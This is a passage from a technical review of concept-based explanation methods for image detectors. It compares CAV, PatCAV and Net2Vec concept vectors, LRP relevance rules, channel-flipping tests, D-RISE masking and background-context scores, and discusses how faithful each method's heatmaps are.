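where $\mu^+$ is the average activation over images with the concept and $\mu^-$ the average over images without it. In the sunlight example this gives (1, 0), provided both sets are equally sunny on average. Pahde and colleagues tested the idea by inserting known features into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin, so that they could measure the true direction. PatCAV came closer to it than the classifier's vector in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, although the classifier separated the images better.

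The condition about sunlight shows a weakness of PatCAV. If most images with wheels also show a road and most images without wheels don't, the difference between the averages will reflect the road as well as the wheels.

Both methods need to know only whether an image contains the concept. Net2Vec, by Fong and Vedaldi, also needs a mask that marks the concept's pixels. It learns weights $w_k$ that combine the channels at each position into a prediction of the mask:

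$$M(x, w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\, a_k^{\tau}(x)\right)$$

In this formula, $a_k^{\tau}$ keeps only the top 0.5% of channel $k$'s activations, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the vector to reduce the difference between the predicted mask and the labelled one. Net2Vec therefore learns to locate the concept, whereas CAV and PatCAV learn the difference between two sets of images.

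In Fong and Vedaldi's results for "wheel", the vector trained on masks was closest to "bicycle", "motorbike" and "carriage", which all have wheels. A vector trained only to tell whether an image contained a wheel was closest to "headlight", and "road" was also among its five nearest neighbours. Headlights and roads tend to appear near wheels.

Fong and Vedaldi also measured how many channels it takes to represent a concept. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, a weighted combination of channels located 76% of the concepts at least as well as the best single channel, and results for object parts were best with eight channels. The method performed poorly when a concept had fewer than about 100 training examples or covered less than 1% of the image. Distant pedestrians and signs in a driving image can easily be that small.

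### How well the maps find the concept

Motzkus and colleagues tested glCA on SSD and Faster R-CNN, both trained on MS COCO. The concepts came from Broden, a collection of more than 60,000 images with labels for objects, parts, materials and other categories. The detectors were not trained on Broden, and neither dataset is specific to driving. The researchers kept only concepts for which a CAV reached more than 85% accuracy, so the results cover only concepts that the networks represented fairly well.

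They measured localisation as

$$\mu_c = \frac{CR^+_{in}}{CR^+_{total}}$$

where $CR^+_{total}$ is all the positive relevance in the concept's map and $CR^+_{in}$ is the part inside the labelled concept area. If a "wheel" map has 10 units of positive relevance and 6 of them lie on wheels, the score is 0.6. The published comparison for SSD covers "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel", and the one for Faster R-CNN covers "eye" and "wheel".

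Net2Vec localised most concepts best when the researchers chose its best layer. They found this unsurprising because Net2Vec trains on masks and the test scores maps against masks. PatCAV scored much lower in most layers because its maps also covered other parts of the object and the background. It did best on "plant", where the other two methods failed to find a good vector. PatCAV maps also changed little from layer to layer, while the choice of layer made a large difference to the other two methods.

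Judging a heatmap by how well it localises a concept assumes that the detector recognises the concept from the concept's own pixels. If a detector inferred wheels from the wheel arches above them, an accurate map would highlight the arches and score badly.

Net2Vec vectors that predicted masks well in training also tended to localise well. A CAV's classification accuracy did not predict localisation, although accuracy is the usual check on a CAV. *FastCAV* (2025), which proposes a quicker way to compute CAVs, repeats Kim and colleagues' rule that poor separation means the network hasn't sufficiently learned the concept at that layer. Good separation, however, doesn't show that the vector represents the concept.

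Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 object concepts in ResNet50, an image classifier. They first trained an ordinary CAV and collected its false positives, the images it classified as containing the concept when they did not. They then trained a second vector using those images as the examples of the concept. Although they used no real examples of the concept to train this vector, it reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary CAVs. The two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Much of an ordinary CAV's accuracy thus seems to come from things that accompany the concept, such as vegetation and stretches of road for "car".

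They also compared vectors with one weight per channel, the form Motzkus and colleagues use. The random-background test puts the object in front of an unrelated scene. Guessing would give 50% in both accuracy columns.

| How the vector was trained | Accuracy | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Positive contribution inside the object's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (CAV) | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
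| Difference of averages (PatCAV) | 82.3% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| Masks, as in Net2Vec | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |

Training on masks gave the lowest ordinary accuracy but the best results in the other two columns, which agrees with what Motzkus and colleagues found in detectors. Some of the drop on random backgrounds may be because the pasted images look artificial, but that would affect all three methods.

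*Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that a CAV can also depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of examples without the concept. If a tester compares wheels in street photographs with random indoor scenes, the classifier can succeed by recognising streets rather than wheels.

### What removing pixels shows

To check whether the maps reflect what the detector uses, Motzkus and colleagues removed pixels in order of their relevance in a glCA map and recorded the class score of one detection. The score fell much faster than when they removed pixels at random. Random removal is an easy baseline, since any map that lies mostly on the object would beat it.

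PatCAV produced an especially strong drop in the class score, even though it usually localised the concept worse. The researchers suggest that its maps include more context and so cover more of what matters for the class in general. With Net2Vec, the score fell quickly at first and then stayed higher. In some layers its maps gave negative relevance to parts of the object outside the concept, so those parts ranked below the empty background, and removing that background had little effect on the score. A fast drop in the class score is therefore a poor indicator of whether a map isolates the chosen concept.

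The researchers also measured the share of the layer's relevance in the concept's direction, which fell sharply towards zero as they removed the top-ranked pixels. They take this as evidence that the explanation is faithful to the detector's use of the concept. This is a useful consistency check, but the same relevance and vector produced the ranking, so a vector that mixed wheels with road could also pass.

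### Which wheels does the vector cover?

Comparing the relevance before and after projection gives a rough measure of how strongly a detector used the concept in each image. When Motzkus and colleagues sorted images by this measure, similar-looking examples ended up together, such as wheels of the same size and orientation on the same type of vehicle. Net2Vec was biased towards large examples, which the researchers attribute to the resolution of its training masks. They conclude that the vectors capture particular examples of a concept more than its full meaning. A vector for "wheel" might fit a medium-sized bicycle wheel seen from the side better than the small wheels of an aeroplane or an office chair.

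From behind, a car's wheels look like narrow dark strips at the bottom of the body. If the "wheel" map for a car ahead in the same lane is faint, the detector may not be using the wheels, or the concept vector may not cover wheels seen from behind.

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) fits a separate concept vector for each image and compares the results with Net2Vec's single vector. The spread of these local vectors shows how much the network's representation of the concept varies between images, which a single vector cannot show.

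Backgrounds also affect the vectors. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, pasted objects onto new scenes and measured how well Net2Vec vectors located them. They averaged the results over seven networks, two of which were detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). The overlap between predicted and true masks for "car" was 6.8% lower on roads than on arbitrary backgrounds, and 10.9% higher on fields. For "street sign" it was 9.7% lower on roads. A tester using such vectors would get less reliable results in road scenes, which are the ones that matter for driving.

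The same study describes how to find the source of the problem by refitting the vector on examples with randomised backgrounds. If the vector then performs more evenly, the bias came from the concept images, but any remaining weakness may lie in the network itself. Schwalbe and colleagues found that even one new background per image gave useful results.

### Surfboards, stop signs and skis

Motzkus and colleagues also used glCA to check whether a detector relies on objects that often accompany people in COCO. They trained Net2Vec vectors for several concepts and applied them to individual "person" detections. In the published examples, the maps for "surfboard", "stop sign" and "skis" show positive relevance concentrated on those objects. A detector doesn't need any of these objects to recognise a person, so the researchers interpret the maps as showing correlations it learned from the dataset.

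They present this result through examples and don't count how many "person" detections depended on such objects. Because the projection doesn't preserve the total, a surfboard's brightness in its own map doesn't measure how much of the score came from it. Removing the surfboard from the photograph and running the detector again would measure this directly for that image.

Relevance away from the object can also be misleading. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes concepts in DINO, an image network trained without labels, that are active around an animal only when the animal is present. A heatmap of such a concept's activity highlights the background, although the concept carries information about the animal. glCA is less prone to this error because it traces relevance back to the pixels.

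### Choosing concepts or discovering them

Choosing a concept in advance saves the tester from searching through channels, but it requires labelled data. A CAV can work with a few dozen images, whereas Net2Vec needs masks and usually many more examples. Broden already has labels for wheels and ears, but a tester interested in reflective vests or brake lights may have to collect and label images. The tester also has to try several layers, and a blank map is hard to interpret because the detector may not use the concept or the vector may be a bad fit.

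The larger drawback is that a tester can find reliance only on concepts someone thought to test. Few people would have listed hurdle bars as a concept for "horse", yet channel-based maps revealed them without any labels.

With discovered concepts, a person has to name each channel after the computation, and some channels are hard to name simply. Fong and Vedaldi found one in AlexNet that responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so the label "sheep" would be wrong for much of what it responds to. A concept spread over eight channels would also appear as eight partial maps.

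A name chosen in advance can be wrong too, and people are less likely to notice. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise discovered vectors, because these have no name at first, but rarely question vectors trained on labels. If a "wheel" vector also encodes road, a tester could report that a detector uses wheels when it actually uses the road. Looking at the images that best match the vector, as one would for a channel, helps catch such errors.

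A tester could also combine the two approaches by discovering the hurdle bars with channel-based maps, collecting more pictures of bars, and fitting a vector to test the concept in other images. Motzkus and colleagues note that glCA can use discovered concepts once someone has converted them into vectors. *ConEx* (2026) automates much of this sequence for saliency maps. It discovers concepts for a class and fits each vector as a difference of averages, using image regions that show the other concepts as counterexamples. This removes most of the labelling and makes the choice of counterexamples less arbitrary, but the search is still limited to concepts the discovery step finds.

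## Do the heatmaps show what the detector actually uses?

A concept-conditional heatmap combines a number, the relevance of one channel for a detection, with a picture of the pixels that relevance came from. To draw the picture, the software runs LRP from the class score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and passes the remaining relevance down to the image. In the three-pixel network from earlier, the map for channel A gives the pixels 2, 1 and 0, and the map for channel B gives them 0, 0.5 and 1.5. The two maps add up to the ordinary heatmap.

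A channel's relevance score and its heatmap could both misrepresent what the detector uses. The relevance score is easier to check, because a tester can switch the channel off and see how much the detector's score changes.

### Switching channels off

In the three-pixel network, setting channel A to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting channel B to zero lowers it by 2. As with the pixels, each drop equals that channel's relevance. This always holds when the score is a weighted sum of the channels.

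A channel's relevance may not match the effect of setting it to zero when more layers lie between the channel and the output. For example, a unit might subtract channel B from channel A and replace a negative result with 0. If A is 3 and B is 2, the unit's value is 1, and the simple LRP formula gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of −2. But setting A to zero lowers the unit by only 1, because its value can't go below 0. The z-plus rule gives A a relevance of 1, which matches this drop, but it gives B a relevance of 0, although setting B to zero would raise the unit from 1 to 3.

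Dreyer and colleagues tested the relevances by concept flipping. For one detection, they summed each channel's relevance over all positions and ranked the channels in a layer by these totals. They set the top channel to zero, reran the rest of the network and recorded the box's class logit. They then repeated this down the ranking, keeping the earlier channels at zero. The faster the logit falls, the better the ranking has identified the channels that the detector depends on.

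Concept insertion instead starts with all channels in the layer set to zero, and the researchers restore them in order of relevance. A good ranking makes the logit rise quickly. Insertion helps when channels duplicate each other. If two channels respond to wheels and either one is enough for "car", switching one off changes little, but restoring one to the zeroed layer brings back much of the score.

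Dreyer and colleagues ran both tests on 100 randomly chosen predictions per model, in about 20 layers of each network. They compared three LRP rules with the plain gradient and with activation. The scores in the table are areas above or below the resulting curves, averaged over the layers, with YOLOv5 first and YOLOv6 second in each cell.

| Ranking by | Flipping (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Variation within a class | Channels needed for 80% of attribution |
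|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 2.39 / 1.45 | 2.78 / 1.37 | 0.73 / 0.94 | 35.1% / 22.5% |
| Gamma | 2.02 / 1.34 | 2.60 / 1.72 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 41.5% / 17.8% |
| Z-plus | 1.85 / 1.20 | 2.46 / 1.65 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 53.0% / 21.9% |
| Gradient | 1.81 / 1.09 | 2.38 / 1.19 | 0.86 / 0.98 | 37.0% / 27.3% |
| Maximum activation | 1.46 / 0.83 | 2.15 / 1.15 | 0.15 / 0.22 | 68.3% / 44.4% |
| Mean activation | 1.43 / 1.00 | 2.09 / 1.35 | 0.21 / 0.29 | 54.3% / 49.2% |

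In concept flipping, all three LRP rules beat activation on both detectors, which supports the argument that a channel can be active without contributing to the detection. The results for insertion on YOLOv6 are less clear, since epsilon barely beat mean activation and the gradient did worse than it.

Dreyer and colleagues explain that epsilon and the gradient capture how the score responds to small changes, whereas gamma and z-plus often do better once many channels are turned off. Insertion starts with every channel off, which may explain why gamma and z-plus did best on YOLOv6. On YOLOv5, though, epsilon did best in both tests.

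The scores are useful for comparing methods on the same detector, but not for comparing detectors, because they depend on the size of each network's logits. They also vary strongly between layers, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to shortcut connections that let information bypass some layers. A heatmap from a layer that the network largely bypasses may be correct but explain little of the detection.

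### Faithfulness and readability

The last two columns of the table measure how much work it takes to read an explanation. With gamma on YOLOv6, 17.8% of a layer's channels account for 80% of the attribution, compared with 44.4% for maximum activation. In a layer with 512 channels, that would be about 91 channels instead of 227. Few people would look through 91 channels to understand one detection, so a figure that shows only the top two or three may leave out much of the explanation.

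Variation is the standard deviation of the channels' attributions across detections of the same class. Activation has the lowest variation, but this is not evidence that it is better, since a method that returned the same numbers for every image would have no variation.

Among the LRP rules, epsilon has the best flipping scores and the most variation. Some of the variation could be genuine, since a detector might recognise one person by the face and another by the legs. Dreyer and colleagues treat the variation mainly as noise and recommend gamma as a compromise in most cases. Z-plus, which they use for most of their heatmaps, has the worst flipping scores of the three on both detectors.

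The usual mix of rules, which applies the epsilon rule near the output, may not avoid this trade-off. Dreyer and colleagues found that epsilon relevances were also noisy in some late layers, so they doubt that the mix always gives stable concept-based explanations.

### The disagreement over plain gradients

In 2026, Heydari and colleagues repeated the flipping and insertion tests on a larger version of YOLOv6, which they had trained to find cars in drone images of the flooded Ahr valley in Germany. They tested every eighth of its 136 convolutional layers on 100 images. Epsilon, the gradient and Grad-CAM (which weights each channel's activation by its gradient) did best. Activation was only slightly better than a random order.

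This confirms that activation is a poor guide, but it contradicts the earlier result for gradients, which scored below all three LRP rules on both detectors tested by Dreyer and colleagues. In that study's segmentation networks, however, the gradient came first in both tests on DeepLabV3+ and in the insertion test on UNet, the street-scene model.

Tests on image classifiers also give mixed results. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) used three classifiers and 1,000 images, replaced the regions that each heatmap ranked highest with blurred copies, and measured how far the class score fell. Several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), gradient maps located objects hardly better than chance, but at the classifier's final layer, deleting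 what they ranked highest still caused a steep fall in confidence.

The disagreement may come partly from the choice of layer. Gradients become noisier as they pass down through a deep network, so they could rank channels in late layers well but pixels badly. It may also come partly from the gradient leaving out the activation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that in many networks the simple LRP formula gives the gradient multiplied by the activation. The gradient alone can rank an inactive channel highly, even though switching that channel off changes nothing. Neither explanation accounts for the opposite results on two versions of YOLOv6, which also differed in their training images and the classes tested.

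The flood detector was weak, so its results are limited evidence. Heydari and colleagues trained it on 435 images after pretraining on other drone footage, and its F1 score for cars was 0.571. F1 combines the share of cars found with the share of detections that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Heydari and colleagues still recommend rules such as z-plus for networks of this kind, even though epsilon gave a better result, because z-plus has done better in tests that compare heatmaps with object masks. However, a heatmap scores worse on those tests if it highlights the background, even when the detector does rely on the background.

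Both flipping studies of detectors come from the Fraunhofer institute that developed L-CRP, which worked with partners in Thessaloniki on the second. Independent tests on a strong driving detector would be more convincing.

### Unnatural internal states

Setting many channels to zero may give the later layers a combination of activations that no real image would produce. The logit could then fall because the network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar activations, even if the channels had little to do with the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes this as off-manifold failure.

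For many channels, zero is an ordinary value that means the pattern is absent, so the first few steps of concept flipping stay fairly close to normal operation. The later steps, and the early steps of insertion, are harder to defend because nearly all the channels in the layer are set to zero. Using the same procedure for every ranking method makes the comparison fairer, but a method could still gain an advantage by giving high ranks to the channels whose removal disrupts the network most.

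Binder and colleagues concede that tests that alter pixels have the same weakness. Such tests create partly implausible images, and different alterations give different results. Binder's team used blurred patches because blurring removes only an image's texture and keeps its colours. Similarly, a test on channels could replace an activation with its average over many images instead of zero. If the methods still ranked in the same order, this would be good evidence that the ranking was not caused by the choice of zero.

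Retraining offers a stricter check. Sixt and colleagues describe ROAR, a test that removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images and trains a new model on what is left. Because the new model is trained on such images, a drop in accuracy can't come from their being unfamiliar. Two well-known explanation methods did worse than a random ranking of pixels in this test. But retraining a detector for every explanation method would take a lot of computation, and the results would apply to the new models rather than the one in the car.

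### Propagation rules that ignore the later layers

Sixt and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection to LRP. They found that, with several of its rules, the heatmap barely depends on the network's later layers. The last layers determine whether the network outputs "dog" or "cat", so such a heatmap can't explain that choice.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test in 2018 that replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. In this test, z-plus maps for the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50 stayed nearly the same even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. The maps also depended only weakly on class, as Tsunakawa and colleagues had found in a detector. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z-plus map for "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel".

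The cause is that z-plus never passes on a negative share. Imagine a network with two units in each layer, in which every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. We can start with all the relevance in the left unit or all of it in the right unit:

| | All relevance starts on the left | All relevance starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| One layer down | 60% left, 40% right | 40% left, 60% right |
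| Two layers down | 52% left, 48% right | 48% left, 52% right |
| Three layers down | 50.4% left, 49.6% right | 49.6% left, 50.4% right |

After three layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, repeatedly multiplying by such non-negative shares leads to a single pattern. The layers above can then change only the map's strength.

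Negative shares prevent this. If each unit passes on 3 times its relevance to one unit and −2 times to the other, a starting relevance of (1, 0) becomes (3, −2) and then (13, −12). Starting from (0, 1) gives (−12, 13), so the two results remain different. But the values grow quickly, which makes the map noisy. Z-plus removes this noise and makes the map readable, but it also makes the map insensitive.

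Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by passing two different sets of random relevance values down from a late layer. The two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule the team tested. The gradient and the simple LRP formula, which the epsilon rule closely follows, do not have this problem. They did not test the gamma rule, which keeps some negative shares.

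Using the simple formula near the output and a more stable rule in the earlier layers also failed to solve the problem. Information from the later layers began to disappear where the stable rule took over. Subtracting the map for other classes, as in the contrastive method described earlier, made the maps more class-specific but did not change the underlying behaviour.

### How far the replies go

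Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped develop LRP, argue that the randomisation test is a bad way to rank explanation methods. A map scores higher the more it changes, so a map of pure noise, which changes completely, scores well. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which helps them score well too.

They also show that a network with some random layers behaves more like the original than one might expect. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake, random layers on top can't make the lake relevant, so a correct map should leave it blank before and after the layers are randomised. Strongly active channels also tend to remain influential. For two equally large groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, their formula gives about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more to a positive output. In ResNet-34, the class scores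 before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated because shortcut connections carried information around it.

These are good reasons to use the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, as Binder and colleagues recommend, and they don't dispute that it should. But Sixt and colleagues' other evidence doesn't depend on randomising the network. The nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" came from a trained network, and so did the relevance that converged from random starting values. Binder and colleagues' reply doesn't answer this part of the objection as it applies to z-plus.

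*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets modified backpropagation maps as showing the input information that the network used in its decision, rather than a score for each input. On this view, the maps can still be useful for finding suspicious features, but it would be harder to justify reading a pixel's brightness as its share of the class score.

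### What this means for two channels in one layer

Concept-conditional heatmaps are especially vulnerable to this problem because they differ only in where the relevance starts. For example, one map starts with all of it in the fur channel, and another starts with all of it in the channel for vertical bars. If the rule converged completely below the layer containing these channels, both maps would show the same picture despite being labelled with different concepts.

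Convolutional networks usually lose less than this. A filter covers only a small patch, so relevance spreads sideways slowly, and two channels active in different parts of the image will have different maps. A map for the bars of a hurdle can therefore still mark the hurdle. The difference between channels at the same position disappears first. Where the horse's leg crosses a bar, the fur map and the bar map might mark the same pixels, although this is where an engineer most needs to tell them apart. In the last layers of ResNet-50, however, the grid has only 7 by 7 positions, and Sixt and colleagues found that a few layers of filters were enough to mix relevance across much of the image.

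Concept flipping can't detect this problem because it tests the relevance that arrives at the chosen layer without using the path from there to the pixels. A channel could therefore pass the test and still have a misleading map. A direct check would be to compare the maps of two channels that are active in the same region with maps that start from random relevance in that region. If all of them look alike, the maps show where the channels were active but not which details they responded to. Choosing a layer closer to the image would also help, because there are fewer steps in which differences between channels can disappear.

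### Masking the image instead

D-RISE, the masking method from *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, hides random parts of the image. Each mask starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. For every masked image, D-RISE looks for the box most similar to the original detection and calculates

$$\text{similarity} = \text{IoU} \times \text{class similarity} \times \text{objectness}$$

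The last factor doesn't apply to detectors without an objectness score. The heatmap is the sum of the masks, each weighted by its similarity. A pixel is bright if the detection tended to persist when that pixel was visible.

With 5,000 masks, this took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on a data-centre graphics card. That time covers all the detections in the image, because they share the same masked images. In a street scene with 50 detections, this works out to 1.4 seconds per detection for YOLOv3, so LRP's speed advantage shrinks if a tester wants to explain every box.

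D-RISE includes the box's position in its similarity score, whereas L-CRP explains only the class score. D-RISE can also explain an object that the detector missed, because the tester can supply any box and class as the target. In one example, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted the straps. This suggests that the detector picked up useful features and failed at a later step.

The same study includes a test with a known answer, which is rare in this field. The researchers added a blue dot at the top-left corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images, then trained YOLOv3 on them. When they later moved the dot to an empty part of a picture, the dot could trigger a false "fire hydrant" detection, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The study shows few examples, but a wrong map would have been obvious because the cause was known in advance. Researchers could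 run the same test on L-CRP and also check whether one of its channels responds to the dot.

On YOLOv3, D-RISE placed the brightest point on the object 85% of the time, compared with 52% for the gradient and 42% for Grad-CAM. In the deletion test, which removes the brightest pixels first, D-RISE only barely beat the gradient (0.0440 against 0.0464, where lower is better). These tests measured the combined similarity that D-RISE is built to explain, while the other two methods explained only a class probability. The tests did not include LRP. Grad-CAM's weak result here is compatible with its good result in the flood study, because a method can rank channels well and still draw a map that covers every similar object in the scene.

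A masking map shows where the detector needed information but not which feature it used there. If hiding a hurdle makes the "horse" detection disappear, the map can't show whether the detector relied on the bars or the grass around them when both fall in the same cell. In an image 640 pixels wide, a cell is 40 pixels across and could completely cover a distant pedestrian. D-RISE feeds the detector images with about half the content missing, so the objection about unnatural inputs applies to it too.

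Later work has improved both the masks and the tests. *D-CRISP* (Andres and Del Ser, 2025) combines random masks with masks that follow regions of similar colour, and reports more faithful maps than random masking alone with YOLOv8 on COCO. Its deletion score counts a box only if it overlaps the original detection. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* found this type of score effective when a scene contains several objects of one class. In a crowd, deleting one pedestrian leaves many other "person" boxes, and a score that accepted any of them would miss the effect. D-CRISP compares only masking methods, so it doesn't show whether they are more faithful than LRP.

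*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) proposes random masking as a control for methods that use a network's internals. If such a method is no more faithful than masking, its access to the network has not made it more faithful. A tester could compare L-CRP's ordinary heatmap for each detection with one produced by random masking. If the two were equally faithful, L-CRP would still provide separate maps for channels, but their value would depend on whether they differ where the channels overlap.

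## How do the heatmaps reveal reliance on the background?

The boxes that people draw around objects when labelling an image roughly separate each object from its surroundings. Dreyer and colleagues lay such a box over a channel's heatmap and measure what share of the relevance falls outside the box. They call this share the channel's context score.

### The context score

For one detection, the context score is the channel's positive relevance outside the box divided by all of its positive relevance. The researchers average this share over $n$ detections of the same class:

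$$C = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{R^+_{\text{out},j}}{R^+_{\text{total},j}}$$

A channel scores 0 if all of its positive relevance lies inside the box and 1 if all of it lies outside.

In the three-pixel network, the box contains $p_1$ and $p_2$. Channel A gives the pixels relevances of 2, 1 and 0, so its context score is 0. Channel B gives them 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so its context score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. In the ordinary heatmap, the share outside the box is only 1.5 / 5 = 0.3.

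That 0.3 is the average of the two channels' scores, weighted by relevance (0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.75). Another detector could also get 0.3 if both its channels scored 0.3, for example because the maps of ordinary object features spill slightly over the edge of a tight box. The ordinary heatmap doesn't distinguish this harmless spill from a channel that responds mainly to the surroundings. With separate maps, the tester can tell the two cases apart and see which channel is responsible.

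A high context score matters only if the channel also has high relevance. If channel B supplied 1% of the class score instead of 40%, less than 1% of the score would come from outside the box. Dreyer and colleagues therefore report both context score and relevance for the YOLOv6 "person" channels they show, which responded to kites, horses with riders, beaches and the splashing water around surfboards.

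The context score also depends on the class. In YOLOv6, the researchers found a wave-like texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. A channel for this texture would have a low context score for "bird" and a high one for "boat".

Computing the same share from a channel's activations would often give too high a result. In one photograph of several giraffes, a channel for spotted skin was active on all of them. When the detector detects one giraffe, most of the activation on the others lies outside the box and would count as context. The relevance map for that detection mostly excludes the other giraffes.

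### Comparing the score with changed backgrounds

If a channel really depends on the background, changing the background should change its relevance. Dreyer and colleagues call the size of this change the background sensitivity:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{|R(x_j) - R(\tilde{x}_j)|}{\max\{|R(x_j)|, |R(\tilde{x}_j)|\}}$$

Here $R(x_j)$ is the channel's relevance in the original image and $R(\tilde{x}_j)$ is its relevance after the change. In the three-pixel network, setting the background pixel $p_3$ to 0 lowers channel B's relevance from 2 to 0.5, so its sensitivity is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Channel A's relevance stays at 3, so its sensitivity is 0. Both sensitivities equal the channels' context scores, as expected in such a simple network.

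The researchers tested how well the two numbers agree in real networks by changing the backgrounds of 60 randomly chosen detections in eight ways. They used plain grey, a random colour, grey noise and coloured noise, each at full strength and in an equal blend with the original. They computed context scores for the 50 most relevant channels of a class, using the 15 detections in which each channel was most relevant. They repeated this in three layers of each network.

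| Map used for the context score | Correlation with sensitivity, YOLOv5 | Correlation with sensitivity, YOLOv6 | Deviation from sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance within the layer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation within the layer | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The deviation is the root mean square difference between the two numbers. The study reports a single value for all its networks, including the two segmentation networks. Activation ranks the channels almost as well as relevance does, but it overestimates their context, so its deviation is about twice as large.

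Tracing the relevance back to the pixels clearly helped on YOLOv5 but made almost no difference on YOLOv6. There is good reason to expect some benefit, because late layers mix an object with its surroundings. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) suggest in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* that pooling, which merges neighbouring activations, may cause this mixing. A map of the layer itself would count the mixed activations as part of the object, whereas a heatmap can trace them back to the surroundings.

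A deviation of 0.17 is fairly large on a scale from 0 to 1. A channel with a context score of 0.3 could easily have a sensitivity of 0.13 or 0.47. The score is good enough for choosing which channels to inspect, but a small difference between two channels' scores means little.

The test is also only partly independent of LRP, because both values it compares come from LRP. Background sensitivity measures the change in a channel's relevance, not in the detector's output. A new background could halve one channel's relevance without changing the class score if another channel compensates.

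A channel's relevance can change even when its activation does not. Suppose channel A contributes +3 to a unit and another channel contributes −1, so the unit's value is 2. If the unit's relevance equals its value, the z-plus rule assigns all of that relevance to channel A. If a new background changes the other contribution to −2, the unit's value falls to 1, and so does A's relevance. Channel A then has a sensitivity of 0.5, although it responds only to the object.

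The correlations are therefore evidence that the heatmaps roughly locate what a channel responds to, but the correlations don't show how much the detector relies on the background.

### Boxes contain background too

The box around a cyclist includes the road visible through the wheels and under the frame, so the context score counts relevance on that road as relevance on the cyclist.

The error can be large. If $p_2$ in the three-pixel network shows a piece of road inside the "person" box, the true background share is 1/3 for channel A instead of 0, and 1 for channel B instead of 0.75. For the ordinary heatmap it is 3/5, twice the measured value. Street-scene datasets such as Cityscapes include outlines of individual objects, so testers could use masks instead of boxes.

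The labels can also make the score too high. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* averaged the D-RISE maps of all detected sinks and found a bright area above the box, where the tap is. The COCO labels don't include the tap in the sink, so a context score would count it as background, though few people would call a detector biased for using it.

### Dogs, frisbees and surfboards

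Dreyer and colleagues also tested whether background channels affect the detector's output. They noticed that channels for dog features were relevant to "frisbee" detections in YOLOv6. When they replaced the dog in a photograph with artificial background, YOLOv6 missed the frisbee.

This is direct evidence of reliance, but it comes from one photograph, and painting out a dog may also alter pixels near the frisbee. Painting out an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture would show whether the editing alone could cause the miss.

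The researchers then left the photographs unchanged and set three dog channels to zero, one after another, in a layer with 512 channels. The "frisbee" logit fell by about 6% in images with both a dog and a frisbee, but hardly changed in images without a dog. This difference suggests that the drop came from losing information about the dog and not from general damage to the network.

A 6% drop is small. It would lower a logit of 2 to 1.88 and the converted score from 0.88 to 0.87, so only detections near the detector's threshold would disappear. The frisbee in the edited photograph may have been near that threshold, or the detector may also have used information about the dog from other channels.

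The team ran the same test on people and surfboards. Switching off "person" channels lowered surfboard scores more than switching off "surfboard" channels lowered person scores. This matches the training data, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard, so the detector has to learn to recognise people without one. In four published examples, switching off three channels made YOLOv6 miss the surfboard. The surfboards highlighted in Motzkus and colleagues' maps of "person" detections may therefore matter less to those detections than they seem to, although those maps came from another detector.

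The result closely follows the co-occurrence figures, and a table of which things appear together is much easier to make than heatmaps. But such a table doesn't show which of the many things that often appear with an object a detector uses, and how often they appear together is an imperfect guide to what helps detection. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from COCO in front of new scenes and rated each pairing by how often that kind of object appears in that kind of scene. Detection was best for moderately typical scenes and worse for both very untypical and very typical ones. The researchers suggest that detectors expect specific details in a very typical scene, and that the new background often lacks them.

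### Legitimate and harmful context

Context is good evidence when the object itself provides too little. The systematic review *Context in object detection* (2025) gives occlusion and rotation as typical cases, and shows an example of a car wheel that cannot be recognised from local features alone. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) also lists noise and poor image quality, but calls for closer scrutiny of the limitations that context may introduce.

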